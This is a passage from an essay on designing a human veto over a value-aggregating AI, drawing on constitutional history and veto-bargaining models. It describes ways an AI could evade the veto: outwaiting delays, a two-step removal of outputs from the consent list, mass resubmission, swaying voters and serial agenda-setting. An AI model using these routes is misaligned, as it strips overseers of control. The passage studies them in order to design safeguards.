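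The king's side reasonably argued that if the Storting could amend the constitution alone, it could legally turn Norway into a republic. In 1881, all six law professors at the country's only university concluded that the king's veto was absolute, although one rejected the others' reasons. The constitution named nobody to settle such a dispute. The government considered a coup, and the Storting's supporters formed militias.

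The liberals who controlled the Storting then impeached the government for advising the king to refuse. The court consisted of nine Supreme Court judges and the seventeen members of the upper chamber, and the liberals had filled every seat in that chamber with their own people. The politicians all voted to convict, outvoting the judges, who all voted to acquit. In February 1884 the court removed the prime minister, Christian August Selmer, from office. The king soon had to accept the liberals' leader as prime minister, as the Storting's *Milestones in Norway's democratic history* recounts. The amendment took effect, although The Spectator had expected the quarrel to continue, perhaps for a generation.

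It took Norway until 1913 to write into its constitution whether a veto can block for good or only delay. The Storting, Norway's parliament, can still consider making the country a republic, and it rejected a proposal to do so on 3 February 2026, according to its *Consideration of proposed amendments to the Constitution*.

Whoever writes a veto rule should state whether it covers changes to the veto itself, and who settles disputes about this. With CEV, the question could come up almost immediately, because the procedure humanity chooses to replace it might have no veto-holder. A holder with an absolute veto over such changes can keep the job forever, but if the holder can only delay them, the AI can abolish the veto by proposing its abolition often enough.

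France's 1791 constitution gave the king no say over constitutional changes but made them very slow. Three legislatures in a row had to ask for a change before a fourth, enlarged by 249 members, could make it. The first two legislatures could not propose changes, so the earliest possible date for one was 1801. The constitution lasted less than a year. A rule that is too hard to change may not protect anything if people lose patience with the whole system.

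Even a clear rule about changes to the veto might not have covered Norway's amendment, which didn't mention the veto. But once ministers had to appear before the Storting, they came to depend on its majority, and within two decades the king could no longer keep a government that the Storting opposed. An AI could similarly leave the veto unchanged and propose changing what the holder gets to read or who appoints the next holder.

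### The bill that the Lords can still block

Britain's unelected House of Lords had an absolute veto over most laws until the Parliament Act 1911. That Act let the elected House of Commons pass a bill without the Lords' consent by approving it in three successive sessions over at least two years. If a bill dealt only with taxes and spending, the Lords could delay it for just one month. The Parliament Act 1949 reduced the requirement for other bills to two sessions over at least one year. Seven Acts became law without the Lords' consent under these rules between 1914 and 2004, the last of which banned hunting with dogs.

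The Lords never agreed to the 1949 Act. The Commons passed it under the 1911 procedure, using its power to override the Lords' veto to shorten that veto. Supporters of hunting argued in court that the 1949 Act was invalid, but in 2005 nine judges unanimously rejected the argument.

The 1911 Act left the Lords an absolute veto over any bill to extend the life of a parliament beyond five years. The exception is sensible because voters need another election to punish a Commons that forces through a bad law. In 2005 the judges considered whether the Commons could use the procedure to delete the exception and then use it again to put off the election. Lord Bingham, the senior judge, thought the Act allowed this, but several of his colleagues thought it didn't.

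An AI that could outwait a suspensive veto might take the same two steps. It could propose a harmless-looking change that removes an output from the list of those needing the holder's consent, wait for the veto to lapse, and then propose that output. To prevent this, the holder's absolute veto would have to cover changes to the list as well.

### Running the same count again

In France and Norway, elections came between one vote and the next, and Norwegians learned something from the vote of 1821 that they couldn't have known in 1816. The British procedure doesn't require an election, but it leaves at least a year in which voters and members of parliament can change their minds. But an AI that reruns the same aggregation on the same inputs will get the same output, apart from any randomness in the method, so nobody would learn anything new about people's values from a third run.

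The veto-holder from the river town, who blocks 80% of disastrous outputs and 20% of good ones, provides a numerical example. One output in a hundred is disastrous, and a good one is worth 10 units. We assume that a suspensive veto loses 2 of those units when it delays a good output, and that people review the proposal again before the veto lapses. We also assume that this review never rejects a good output, which favors the suspensive veto. The table shows the harm prevented minus the benefit lost, per output.

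| Type of veto | Disaster costs 100 | Disaster costs 1,000 | Disaster costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| absolute | −1.2 | 6.0 | 78 |
| suspensive, second look stops 90% of blocked disasters | 0.3 | 6.8 | 72 |
| suspensive, second look stops half | 0.0 | 3.6 | 40 |
| suspensive, second look stops none | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

If the second look is only a rerun, a delaying veto prevents no disasters and the town gets its good plans late. The last row assigns no value to postponing a disaster, although the delay may be worth something to people who would otherwise die sooner. With a very good second look, a delaying veto is better than an absolute one until a disaster is about 200 times as bad as a good output is good. If the second look stops only half of the blocked disasters, that threshold falls to about 40 times.

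The most useful change between runs would be new evidence that the AI didn't produce. Suppose the AI proposes the levee because it predicts that six of the dam's 55 supporters would switch if they knew how long levees last. The holder blocks the levee for a year. Engineers publish the evidence, the residents argue about it, and the town votes. If the levee gets 51 votes, the prediction was about right. If it still gets 45, the AI has probably misunderstood either the residents or the effect of the evidence. Either way, the town learns much more than it would from another run.

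This test becomes less useful the further an AI extrapolates. A suspensive veto of a few years can check a modest extrapolation, but not one as ambitious as CEV's. If the residents still preferred the dam afterwards, the AI could answer that they hadn't thought for long enough.

When people can't check the prediction by waiting, a separate team could rebuild the system with its own data and methods. France's ban on serving three terms in a row had a similar purpose, because three assemblies with overlapping members might repeat one assembly's mistake. The evidence so far suggests that different AIs are a weaker safeguard than different people. In the South Korean reactor exercise by Jang and colleagues, all six language models ended up on the opposite side from the real panel, so requiring three AIs to approve an output would have let the same mistake through.

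The AI must also not be able to manufacture the new evidence. Carl Johan used the delay to spread fear of an invasion and nearly won a postponement. An AI that talks to every resident each day could sway opinion far more in a year, perhaps without intending to, if it explains its own plan better than the alternatives. At a minimum, someone other than the AI should inform the voters and count the votes.

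Delay also gives politicians a reason, which an AI lacks, to drop proposals they care little about. A Norwegian politician who backed a bill through three Stortings had to win elections in the meantime and spend time that could have gone to other bills. An AI can resubmit a thousand proposals and wait for all of them, while the residents bear the consequences of the delay. Designers could limit how many blocked outputs may return each year, which would force the AI to choose the ones that matter most.

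Finally, people have to agree on what counts as the same output. If any change restarts the delay, the AI has a reason to keep known flaws in the plan, as the Norwegian committee did in 1818. But if all changes are allowed, the AI can win support for a harmless version and put a different one into effect. Under the 1911 Act's reasonable rule, a bill still counts as the same if its only changes are the Lords' own amendments or ones that the passage of time has made necessary, and the Speaker, who chairs the Commons, decides whether it does. A similar rule for an AI would allow changes that answer the veto holder's objections, and somebody other than the AI or the holder would check them.

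### When waiting does the harm

The table's 2 units for a delay are a guess, and in an emergency a delay could do more harm than the plan would do good, if people die while waiting. A dispute can also get worse during a long delay, as it did over Irish self-government. The Commons first passed the bill in January 1913, and it became law in September 1914. By then its opponents in Ulster had raised and armed a private militia, and Britain was at war. Parliament suspended the Act at once, and it never took effect. Passing it in 1913 might have provoked the same resistance, but the delay gave both sides more time to prepare for a fight.

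Emergencies could be exempt from the veto, but someone other than the AI or the veto holder should declare them. The AI could describe anything as urgent, and an obstinate holder could refuse to declare any emergency. Britain exempts one narrow subject, money, and the Speaker certifies which bills qualify. A town could similarly let the emergency services certify that a flood is coming. The exemption should cover only what the emergency requires, so the AI could lay sandbags and open the floodgates tonight, but its plan to move the town uphill would still need the usual vote.

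The length of the delay should also depend on the subject. It needs to be long enough for new evidence to arrive but short enough that the proposal is still useful afterwards. If no delay meets both conditions, a suspensive veto either works as an absolute one or delays the proposal for no benefit, and the designers should decide openly which they want. Rivals can also shorten the time in which a proposal stays useful, as they could for the Last Judge.

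### Outputs that nobody can undo

Parliament could legalise hunting with dogs again next year if it decided the ban was a mistake. For most laws, wrongly letting a veto lapse does harm only until the law is repealed. But if an AI moves everybody into computers, as in Yudkowsky's example, or starts a successor that nobody can switch off, people may be unable to reverse it with a later vote.

Wrongly blocking such an output is usually easier to correct than wrongly allowing it, because the plan still exists and the holder or a successor can approve it once they have seen better evidence. A suspensive veto keeps that choice open only until it lapses. The irreversible plan then goes ahead even if nobody has answered the objection. This is the best argument for an absolute veto, and the table supports it, since permanent disasters are likely to do the most harm. The Lords' remaining veto has a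 similar justification, because it protects the election at which voters can correct everything else.

The argument fails when inaction would itself be disastrous, as it would for a town about to flood. Somebody then has to compare two permanent losses, and an absolute veto is not necessarily the cautious choice.

It is also hard to say which outputs are irreversible. A levee is easy to remove, but a dam floods a valley, and even a change in school policy permanently affects the children who go through it. A veto holder who could freely decide which outputs count as irreversible would soon have an absolute veto over everything, while letting the AI decide would leave the holder with almost no absolute veto. It would be safer to write a short list in advance that includes launches that can't be recalled, the loss of the means to shut the AI down, and changes to the veto or to the list itself.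 The list would still miss something, so a third party should be able to add to it.

If the holder of an absolute veto served a single term of a few years, a successor could reconsider a blocked plan and lift the veto. The public would avoid the kind of wait that The Spectator feared in 1884, when it thought Norwegians might not get a new king for forty years. The AI would still need one holder's actual consent before doing anything permanent.

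## How many votes should it take to overturn a veto?

A bad veto can last until the holder's term ends, but an assembly or a public vote could overturn it much sooner. How easily they can do so depends on the override threshold, the share of votes required. The threshold also affects what the AI proposes, because an AI that can predict a veto may change its output to avoid one.

### A levee six metres high

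Suppose the river town has agreed to build a levee and is arguing only about its height. The default is no levee, which counts as a height of 0. The residents' combined values favour 10 metres, while the veto-holder wants 3. Everyone judges a height only by how far it is from the one they want.

To the holder, a 6-metre levee is exactly as bad as no levee, because each is 3 metres from the holder's preferred height. The holder will therefore accept anything up to 6 metres. The AI would propose 10 metres if there were no veto, but it proposes 6 because that is the closest height to 10 that the holder will accept.

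When the assembly can override a veto, the outcome also depends on the member whose vote decides whether the override passes. If that member wants a 4-metre levee, they will support anything up to 8 metres over having none. The AI can then propose 8, and the holder accepts because the assembly would override a veto. If a higher threshold gives the deciding vote to someone who wants only 2 metres, that member will support at most 4. The AI then does better by satisfying the holder, and the result returns to 6.

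The table works this out for an assembly of 15 whose sixth, seventh and eighth most cautious members want 2, 4 and 6 metres.

| Votes needed to override | Deciding member wants | Deciding member accepts up to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (simple majority) | 6 m | 12 m | 10 m |
| 9 (three-fifths) | 4 m | 8 m | 8 m |
| 10 (two-thirds) | 2 m | 4 m | 6 m |
| no override possible | – | – | 6 m |

In this assembly, a two-thirds threshold protects the holder as much as an absolute veto would. If nearly all the members wanted about 10 metres, the AI would get its 10 metres under any of the three thresholds. The effect of a threshold therefore depends on how much the members near that threshold disagree.

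*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) developed the basic model, in which one side makes an offer and the other can only accept or reject it. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) reviews later versions that include a president and an override. In these models, someone who wants *p* and faces a lower default *q* accepts any offer from *q* to 2*p* − *q*.

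The formula also shows why the default matters. If the town already has a 2-metre bank, the holder accepts at most 4 metres. If erosion will make doing nothing as bad as a levee of minus 4 metres, the holder accepts up to 10 metres, and the veto has no effect. Romer and Rosenthal's main finding was that the proposer gains most when the default is worst.

Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing this in Oregon, where school boards needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal limit. The limit rose by 6% a year from a figure based on the district's spending in 1916. Where the limit was low, a board could ask for a lot, because voters who refused would get very poor schools. They drew the odd conclusion that most voters may be better off if a board can raise some tax without asking them. Similarly, a town that keeps its old pumps working strengthens its veto-holder's position, because refusing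 the AI's plan then does less harm.

### Why anyone would ever use a veto

If everyone in the model knows what everyone else wants, nobody vetoes anything, because the AI never makes an offer that will fail. Cameron and McCarty report a proof by David Primo that letting the proposer try again after a veto doesn't change the offers. Trying again helped the AI in earlier examples only because the veto holder made mistakes.

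Vetoes occur once the AI is unsure what the holder wants. Suppose the holder may want 3 metres and accept up to 6, or want 2 metres and accept only up to 4. Proposing 4 is safe but leaves the AI 6 metres short of its 10-metre target. Proposing 6 leaves it 4 metres short if the holder accepts and 10 short if the holder vetoes. Proposing 6 gives a smaller average shortfall whenever the AI thinks the chance of acceptance is above two-thirds, so up to a third of such proposals would end in a veto.

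A holder can exploit this uncertainty by refusing an acceptable offer now to seem tougher later. Presidents do this to Congress, but an AI that has modelled the holder's mind in detail would be harder to bluff.

The proposer may also be unsure who will cast the deciding vote on an override. In that case, according to *Cameron*, adambrown.info's notes on Charles Cameron's book about veto bargaining, the theory predicts that the override vote will be close and that, if it fails, Congress will send the president the same bill again.

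Bargaining also creates a problem particular to a value-aggregating AI. If the AI proposes 6 metres as a compromise and nobody objects, residents may conclude that their combined values favoured 6, when they favoured 10. If designers forbade bargaining, the AI would propose 10, the holder would refuse, and a deciding member who wants 4 would not vote to override. The town would get no levee, although the holder and the supporters of 10 metres would all have preferred one of 5. It seems better to let the AI compromise and require it to publish the 10-metre figure alongside its 6-metre proposal.

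### Hamilton's bargain

The best-known override threshold is the two-thirds vote that the US Constitution requires in each house of Congress. Alexander Hamilton called the president's veto a "qualified negative", meaning a refusal that is not final, and defended it in *Federalist 73* in March 1788. He considered the objection that someone who can stop bad laws can also stop good ones, and replied that the greatest fault of American government was how often its laws changed. He thought anything that slowed lawmaking would probably do more good than harm, so preventing a number of bad laws justified losing "a few good laws".

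In the earlier algebra, Hamilton was arguing that *B*, the benefit lost when a veto holder blocks something good, is usually small. That is plausible for an AI that proposes a thousand changes a year, since people would struggle to keep up with them, but much less plausible for an AI that runs the town's pumps, where a veto could cause a sudden change instead of preventing one.

Hamilton also expected presidents to use the veto cautiously, since Congress was stronger and challenging it was risky. A veto-holder with nothing to fear from the assembly would lack this reason for restraint.

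### What the American record shows

U.S. presidents have vetoed at least 2,599 bills since 1789. The Senate's *Vetoes by President Donald J. Trump* gives a total of 2,597, which leaves out two that Trump issued at the end of 2025. Kosar (2008) counted 110 overrides up to July 2008 in *Regular Vetoes and Pocket Vetoes*. Congress had overridden two more vetoes by January 2026, bringing the total to 112, or about 4% of all vetoes.

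About two-fifths of presidential vetoes were "pocket vetoes", which Congress cannot override. If Congress adjourns within ten days of sending the president a bill, the president can kill it by not signing. Congress has overturned about 7% of regular vetoes, and about 14% of those issued since 1961. Presidents have sometimes returned a bill unsigned during a congressional break and called this a pocket veto, but Congress counted it as a regular one (Brookings, 2024). Whoever holds a veto over an AI should not be able to make a veto final by choosing when to issue it. If the assembly is away, its time to respond could start when it returns.

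These counts don't measure the veto's influence. In the levee example, the town would record no vetoes or overrides under any threshold, yet the levee's height ranges from 6 to 10 metres. Cameron and McCarty conclude that the frequency of vetoes is no measure of how much power a veto gives. The House of Representatives' *Presidential Vetoes* page says that even the threat of a veto can change a bill long before it reaches the president.

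Close votes show what a threshold does. In February 1866, the Senate voted 30 to 18 to overturn President Andrew Johnson's veto of a bill extending the Freedmen's Bureau, which helped people newly freed from slavery. That was two votes short of the required two-thirds. In April, it overturned his veto of a civil rights bill by 33 to 15, one vote more than it needed. With a three-fifths threshold, both Senate votes would have succeeded. If those vetoes were mistakes, as most people would now say, the two-thirds threshold let one of them stand.

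Support for a bill can fall after a veto, as it did for the two bills vetoed in 2025. One concerned water projects in Colorado and the other a Native American tribe in Florida. NOTUS's *Dozens Of House Republicans Break With Trump* reports that both chambers had passed them unanimously. Axios' *House Republicans vote to sustain Trump vetoes* (2026) reports that the House votes to override were only 248 to 177 and 236 to 188, or 58% and 56%. Both vetoes would have been overturned in the House under a simple majority rule, but not under a three-fifths rule.

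The bills had not changed since the unanimous votes, but many Republicans changed sides after a president from their own party objected. An override is therefore a weak check if the people voting on it depend on the veto-holder for their careers. Nobody who votes on overriding a veto of an AI's actions should owe their seat to the veto-holder.

### Half, three-fifths or two-thirds

Real constitutions use quite different thresholds. McGrath, Rogowski and Ryan (2018), in *Veto Override Requirements and Executive Success*, give these examples.

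| Threshold | Countries | US states |
|---|---|---|
| simple majority | Brazil, Colombia, Peru, Estonia | 6 |
| three-fifths | Uruguay, Poland | 7 |
| two-thirds | United States, Argentina, Chile, Mexico, Ukraine | 37 |

McGrath and colleagues tested whether the threshold matters by comparing the budgets that governors of American states requested with those that legislatures passed between 1987 and 2011. The final budget was $20 to $33 per resident closer to the governor's request in states with a three-fifths or two-thirds threshold than in states with a simple-majority threshold. The average budget at the time was roughly $1,300 to $1,800 per resident. In Alabama, which has a simple-majority threshold, a higher threshold would move the budget $96 million to $158 million closer to the governor's request.

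The study was observational, so states with strong governors may differ in ways that the researchers couldn't measure, though they accounted for many other influences, including the parties' strength and the governor's other budget powers. The evidence for a difference between three-fifths and two-thirds was only suggestive, partly because so few states use three-fifths. A designer can therefore be fairly confident that requiring more than a simple majority strengthens the veto-holder, but has little evidence for choosing between three-fifths and two-thirds.

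A veto may seem pointless if a simple majority can both pass a bill and override the veto. Kentucky requires only a majority of each chamber's members for an override. The Kentucky Legislature (2025) lists 24 bills that the governor vetoed in full that year, and lawmakers overrode him on all 24. But Republicans held about four-fifths of the seats and the governor was a Democrat, so a two-thirds threshold would not have prevented those overrides either.

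Even a weak veto can make lawmakers reconsider. In 1993, Estonia's president Lennart Meri rejected a law on foreign residents and proposed amendments based on expert advice. Parliament changed the law, although a simple majority could have overruled him. Such a veto works much like a fixed delay, which can test whether support lasts without requiring a larger majority.

### A sixth of the power

Power indices can compare thresholds before anyone knows who will vote or what they will want. Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, imagined people joining a bill's supporters one at a time in random order. The person who gives the bill enough support to pass is pivotal, and each person's power is the share of possible orders in which they are pivotal. By this measure, the US president had about a sixth of the power to make federal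 law, and the House and Senate had about five-twelfths each. The president therefore had nearly 40 times as much power as a single senator.

The president's one-sixth share of power comes almost directly from the override threshold. The president's support makes the difference only if more than half but less than two-thirds of each house has already joined. If everyone joins in random order, the president must therefore join between one-half and two-thirds of the way through, and the chance of that is about 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. A three-fifths threshold would give the president about a tenth of the power, an absolute veto would give half, and a simple-majority threshold would give none.

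The same calculation works for the town. With 15 assembly members and one veto-holder, the holder can join in any of 16 positions. If overturning a veto takes a two-thirds vote, the holder is pivotal in two of those positions and so has one-eighth of the power. If it takes three-fifths, the holder's share is one-sixteenth, the same as an ordinary member's.

The index does not account for what people want, so it can mislead. In the levee example, the holder had an eighth of the power under a two-thirds threshold and would have had half under an absolute veto, but the town got a 6-metre levee either way. A power index is more useful for writing a rule that will outlast its first users than for predicting the next decision.

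### The price of agreement

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed a way to choose a voting threshold. They weighed the harm that decisions do to people who voted against them and the effort it takes to reach agreement. Requiring more votes reduces the harm, which disappears at unanimity because anyone can block a decision. But it also increases the effort, especially near unanimity, when each remaining holdout can demand large concessions. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the harm and the effort, so it should be higher for decisions that could ruin people than for minor ones.

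Failing to agree on an override can do much more harm than the time spent arguing, because a good output stays blocked. To see how this affects the choice of threshold, suppose an assembly of 15 votes on every veto by the holder in the earlier example, who blocks 80% of disastrous outputs and 20% of good ones. Each member judges independently, voting to overturn a mistaken veto 70% of the time and a justified one 40% of the time. The last three columns again show the net gain per output if a disaster causes a loss of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 units.

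| Votes needed | Mistaken vetoes overturned | Justified vetoes overturned | Disaster costs 100 | Disaster costs 1,000 | Disaster costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (simple majority) | 95% | 21% | 0.5 | 6.2 | 62.9 |
| 9 (three-fifths) | 87% | 10% | 0.5 | 7.0 | 72.1 |
| 10 (two-thirds) | 72% | 3% | 0.2 | 7.2 | 76.7 |
| 12 (four-fifths) | 30% | 0.2% | −0.6 | 6.6 | 78.5 |
| no override possible | 0% | 0% | −1.2 | 6.0 | 78.0 |

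The best threshold rises with the stakes, as Buchanan and Tullock would expect. A simple majority or three-fifths works best for the mildest disasters, two-thirds for moderate ones and four-fifths for the worst, so a single threshold for everything would be a poor choice. A town could let a simple majority overturn a veto of a new bus route but require four-fifths for anything that might be catastrophic.

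These figures assume that members make mistakes independently, but a persuasive AI could mislead many of them at once. If one disaster in ten comes with an argument that convinces all 15 members, the assembly will overturn those vetoes at any threshold. If each disaster does 10,000 units of harm, this loses an average of 8 units per output, which makes an absolute veto better than any threshold in the table.

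### Veto-holders already inside the rule

Some aggregation rules already give certain people a veto, whether or not the designers meant them to. In 1969 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that this must happen whenever a finite group ranks three or more options under a rule that meets four conditions:

- The rule works for any rankings that people might have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too.
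- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- If the group ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C. (Ties need not carry over in this way.)

Under any such rule, some set of people forms what theorists call an oligarchy. If all its members prefer A to B, the group ranks A above B. If even one member prefers A to B, the group cannot rank B above A, so every member has a veto. The oligarchy can be one person (a dictator), a few people, or everybody.

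Suppose the oligarchy in the river town includes all 100 residents. They all prefer the levee to moving uphill, so the levee ranks above moving. But they disagree about the dam, so it ties with both. This rule meets all four conditions, but the AI can't choose between the dam and the levee. If the oligarchy consisted of five landowners, the AI could settle more questions, because only five people would have to agree. But each of the five could block it, and overriding the official veto-holder would not affect their power, because that power comes from how the AI combines preferences.

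Most familiar rules avoid oligarchy by breaking one of the conditions. The Borda count breaks the third, which is why adding a second dam site changed the winner. Majority rule breaks the fourth, because it can produce a cycle. Requiring two-thirds doesn't prevent cycles, because in Condorcet's example of three people with circular preferences, each step of the cycle has exactly two-thirds support. An AI that could compare how strongly different people feel would also avoid oligarchy, because Gibbard's theorem covers only rankings.

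Each solution has a drawback, and designers may reasonably prefer a small oligarchy to cycles or to letting duplicates change the winner. But they should know who is in the oligarchy before they appoint another veto-holder and debate how many votes it takes to overrule that person.

### Who votes on the override?

Elected representatives are the obvious choice to vote on overturning a veto, because they can question both the AI's engineers and the veto-holder, and voters can remove them afterwards. But the AI whose proposals they vote on might be very good at finding a majority. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a proposer who can make one offer after another, adapting each to whatever has already passed.

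Suppose three districts have 4 million each. The AI proposes to take everything from the third, give the other two 5 million each and put the remaining 2 million into a project of its own. Two districts gain, so the plan passes. Next it proposes 6 million for the first district, nothing for the second and 1 million for the third. Two of the three would gain again, and the AI's share would rise to 5 million.

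Ali and colleagues proved that this can work even on voters who anticipate what comes next. If the range of possible policies is rich enough, the proposer gets its favourite outcome from any starting point. An override vote should therefore be a single yes or no on the output that the veto holder blocked. If the vote fails, the AI should not be able to keep proposing new packages until one passes.

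A public vote partly avoids party loyalty, but it makes the threshold more important. Suppose the veto holder blocks the dam to protect the 45 residents whose land it would flood. If a simple majority can overturn the veto, the 55 people who wanted the dam can do it, and the landowners get no protection. A two-thirds threshold would require at least 12 landowners to agree, presumably in return for compensation. People who vote while the river is rising will approve almost anything, so Romer and Rosenthal's warning about bad defaults applies here too.

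The rule must also specify whether the threshold is a share of those who take part or of everyone eligible to vote. The US Supreme Court decided in 1919 that an override needs two-thirds of the members present, provided that a majority attends. In the House, 146 of 435 members could therefore be enough. The choice matters little in a legislature where nearly everyone votes, but if 30% of a town's residents vote in a referendum, 20% of residents can overturn a veto under a two-thirds rule. A threshold based on all eligible voters would prevent that, but staying at home would then in effect be a vote to keep the veto. A minimum turnout might be a reasonable compromise.

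The quickest way to hold an override vote would be through the aggregator, which already has a model of everyone's values and could finish in seconds, with full turnout and no campaign. But if it uses the same values and majority rule that produced the output, it will approve that output again. A higher threshold would stop some bad plans, such as one in which a united 51% harms the other 49%. But designers could put that threshold into the aggregation rule from the start and get the same protection without a veto-holder.

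Like CEV's internal brakes, an override by the AI fails when the AI has misunderstood people. If it wrongly predicts that all 100 residents would come to favour moving uphill, it will count 100 votes for overturning the veto, enough to pass any threshold.

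## What happens when one person can block everyone?

On paper, the king of the Belgians and the grand duke of Luxembourg could each veto any law, and parliament could not override them. But when each refused a law on grounds of conscience, it took effect anyway. In Liechtenstein, a prince threatened to use a similar veto, and voters let him keep it.

### Belgium, April 1990

Belgium's Senate voted in November 1989 to allow abortion in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy for women in distress, and the Chamber of Representatives agreed on 29 March 1990. The next day, King Baudouin wrote to the prime minister, Wilfried Martens, that his conscience would not let him sign the bill. In the letter, reprinted in *L’article 93 de la Constitution belge et l’impossibilité de régner du Roi* (Behrendt and Vrancken, 2018), Baudouin asked whether freedom of conscience applied to everyone except the king.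 But he accepted that he could not block the country's democratic institutions, and he invited the politicians to find a legal way out.

They had not prepared one. *Belgian Politics in 1990* (Couttenier, 1991) reports that politicians had dismissed press rumours of a refusal.

Martens used a clause that lets ministers take over if the king is unable to reign. It dates from 1831 and was probably written with George III of Britain in mind, who had lost his reason. On 3 April, with Baudouin's consent, the ministers declared that his conscience made him unable to reign, took over his powers and signed the law. Two days later, the two chambers met together and restored his powers by 254 votes to none, with 94 abstentions.

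Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Belgian King Back on Throne but Future Remains in Doubt* thought that only a physical or mental illness could make a king unable to reign. The opposition parties also criticised the procedure. The king had agreed to it, but Behrendt and Vrancken point out that ministers can declare a king unable to reign against his will, without asking parliament first. A veto subject to such a clause lasts only as long as the ministers tolerate it.

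Martens promised a permanent solution. Simons (1991) records in *Révision de la Constitution* that when members of a parliamentary committee asked about it a year later, he said the government would propose opening the article on royal assent to revision at the end of the parliament's term. The text was never changed, and Belgium instead removed the veto by reinterpreting it. Lawyers now read the king's signature as a certificate that parliament followed the correct procedure, so he can sign a law he detests.

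### Luxembourg, 2008

Luxembourg changed its constitution after Grand Duke Henri said he would not approve a bill to legalise euthanasia. Parliament had approved the bill in 2008 by 30 votes to 26, BioEdge reports. Opinion polls put public support at over 70%, according to *Luxembourg is to allow euthanasia from 1 April*.

Luxembourg's constitution gave the grand duke three months to approve and publish a law, and a bill he left unsigned lapsed, so he could veto a bill by doing nothing. The Conseil d'Etat's *Projet de révision de l'article 34 de la Constitution* (2008), an opinion from the state's advisory council, said his part in lawmaking had become "purely formal" in practice. The government proposed to remove the requirement for his approval and leave him only the duty to publish.

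The amendment passed its first vote on 11 December by 56 to 0 with one abstention, according to JURIST's *Luxembourg parliament limits monarch's legislative role* (2008). Many deputies who opposed the euthanasia bill must therefore have agreed with its supporters about who should decide, and voted to remove the one power that could still stop it.

The Conseil d'Etat noted that the amendment ending Henri's veto needed his approval under the old rules, so he could have blocked it. The amendment also had to take effect quickly, because parliament had given the euthanasia bill its final approval on 18 December and the three months would run out on 18 March. The amendment is dated 12 March 2009, and Luxembourg's *Loi du 16 mars 2009 sur l’euthanasie et l’assistance au suicide* (2009) followed two days before the deadline.

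A petition could have upset this timetable. Henckes (2008) pointed out in *Résolution*, a draft resolution put before parliament, that 25,000 voters could demand a referendum on the amendment, and that the country could not hold one before the June elections.

Paul-Henri Meyers, who chaired parliament's constitutional committee at the time, later set out the government's reasons in *La monarchie constitutionnelle* (2019). He explains that a monarch whom nobody can vote out should not take sides in a party dispute, but has to if his signature means consent. Removing the veto therefore protected Henri's conscience as well as parliament's decision.

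### Liechtenstein, 2011 and 2012

Alois, the crown prince of Liechtenstein, has acted as head of state for his father since 2004. In August 2011, a month before a referendum on legalising abortion in the first twelve weeks, he announced that he would refuse the reform even if voters approved it. Just over 52% voted against it, so he never had to carry out the threat.

Campaigners then proposed ending the prince's veto over laws that voters had approved in a referendum, while keeping his veto over laws passed only by parliament. In the Liechtenstein government's official voters' brochure, *Information zur Volksabstimmung* (2012), they called this a moderate change and argued that a strong prince needs a strong people. Alois threatened to quit if they won. On 1 July 2012, 76.1% of voters rejected the proposal, as The Local reported in *Liechtenstein votes to keep royal veto*.

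Alois was in a much better position than Henri. He had sided with a narrow majority of voters, while Henri opposed a law that most of his country wanted. Alois may have helped to create that majority, since some supporters of the reform may have seen no point in voting for a law he would refuse. But in 2003, about 64% of Liechtenstein's voters had also approved a constitution that confirmed the prince's veto and allows them to abolish the monarchy without his consent. Nobody in Luxembourg had voted on the grand duke's veto in living memory, and politicians had come to treat it as a formality.

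Luxembourg's deputies could remove the veto and keep Henri, who didn't threaten to leave, but Liechtenstein's voters risked losing an acting head of state whose family was worth $5 billion by Forbes's estimate. The 76% vote therefore partly reflects their wish to keep the prince, which makes it weaker evidence that they wanted him to have a veto.

A company that both ran a value-aggregating AI and held a veto over it could threaten to withdraw the AI if voters removed the veto. If a town depends on the AI for its pumps and its budget, residents may vote to keep a veto they dislike rather than lose the system.

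Alois at least announced his refusal before the vote, so people could argue about it and vote knowing what he would do. Someone with a veto over an AI could publish a list of the kinds of output they expect to refuse, which would give the public time to object before an urgent case arises.

### Poland's liberum veto

In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, every member of the lower house of parliament, the Sejm, had a veto. By calling out "I do not allow", a deputy could end the session and cancel everything it had passed. The nobles reasoned that they were all equal, so nobody could impose a law on any of them without consent. They also valued the veto as protection against kings who wanted absolute power.

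In 1652, Władysław Siciński became the first deputy to end a session of the Polish-Lithuanian parliament, the Sejm, with the liberum veto, which let any single deputy block it. He refused to let the session run past its time limit and then left, so his colleagues could not persuade him to change his mind. Some historians suspect he was acting for the magnate Janusz Radziwiłł, but nobody has found evidence of it.

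Of about 150 Sejms between 1573 and 1763, roughly a third passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. Only one session passed any laws during the reign of Augustus III, which covered the last thirty years of that period.

The Sejm had so many veto-holders that even very reasonable people would often have brought it to a halt. If each of its roughly 170 deputies decided independently and was willing to block only one session in 420, a third of all sessions would still fail.

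Foreign governments exploited the veto that each deputy held in the Sejm, Poland's parliament. An ambassador could stop a law by bribing one deputy, but needed the support of the whole chamber to pass one. Poland's neighbours wanted it to stay weak, so they bribed deputies to break up sessions. In 1764 Russia and Prussia agreed by treaty to preserve the veto, and in 1768, under Russian pressure, the Sejm wrote it into a set of permanent laws.

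Polish nobles could get around the veto by forming a league called a confederation, because a Sejm held under one decided by majority. Reformers used this procedure in 1764 to pass several changes, and again in the Sejm that opened in 1788. That Sejm adopted the constitution of 3 May 1791, which abolished the liberum veto. Russia invaded the following year, with the support of Polish nobles who opposed the constitution, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves.

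Many historians regard the veto as a major cause of the Commonwealth's decline, although the Commonwealth also had a small army and very powerful magnates. The remedy worked as intended, but it came when the neighbours who benefited from the old rule were already strong enough to reimpose it.

Under the liberum veto, a deputy who objected to one tax could also undo weeks of unrelated work. Similarly, if an AI sends its veto-holder thirty decisions in one package, an objection to a bus route would block the repair of a floodgate. Letting the holder decide on each item separately would avoid this, except where the items depend on one another.

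### The five vetoes in the Security Council

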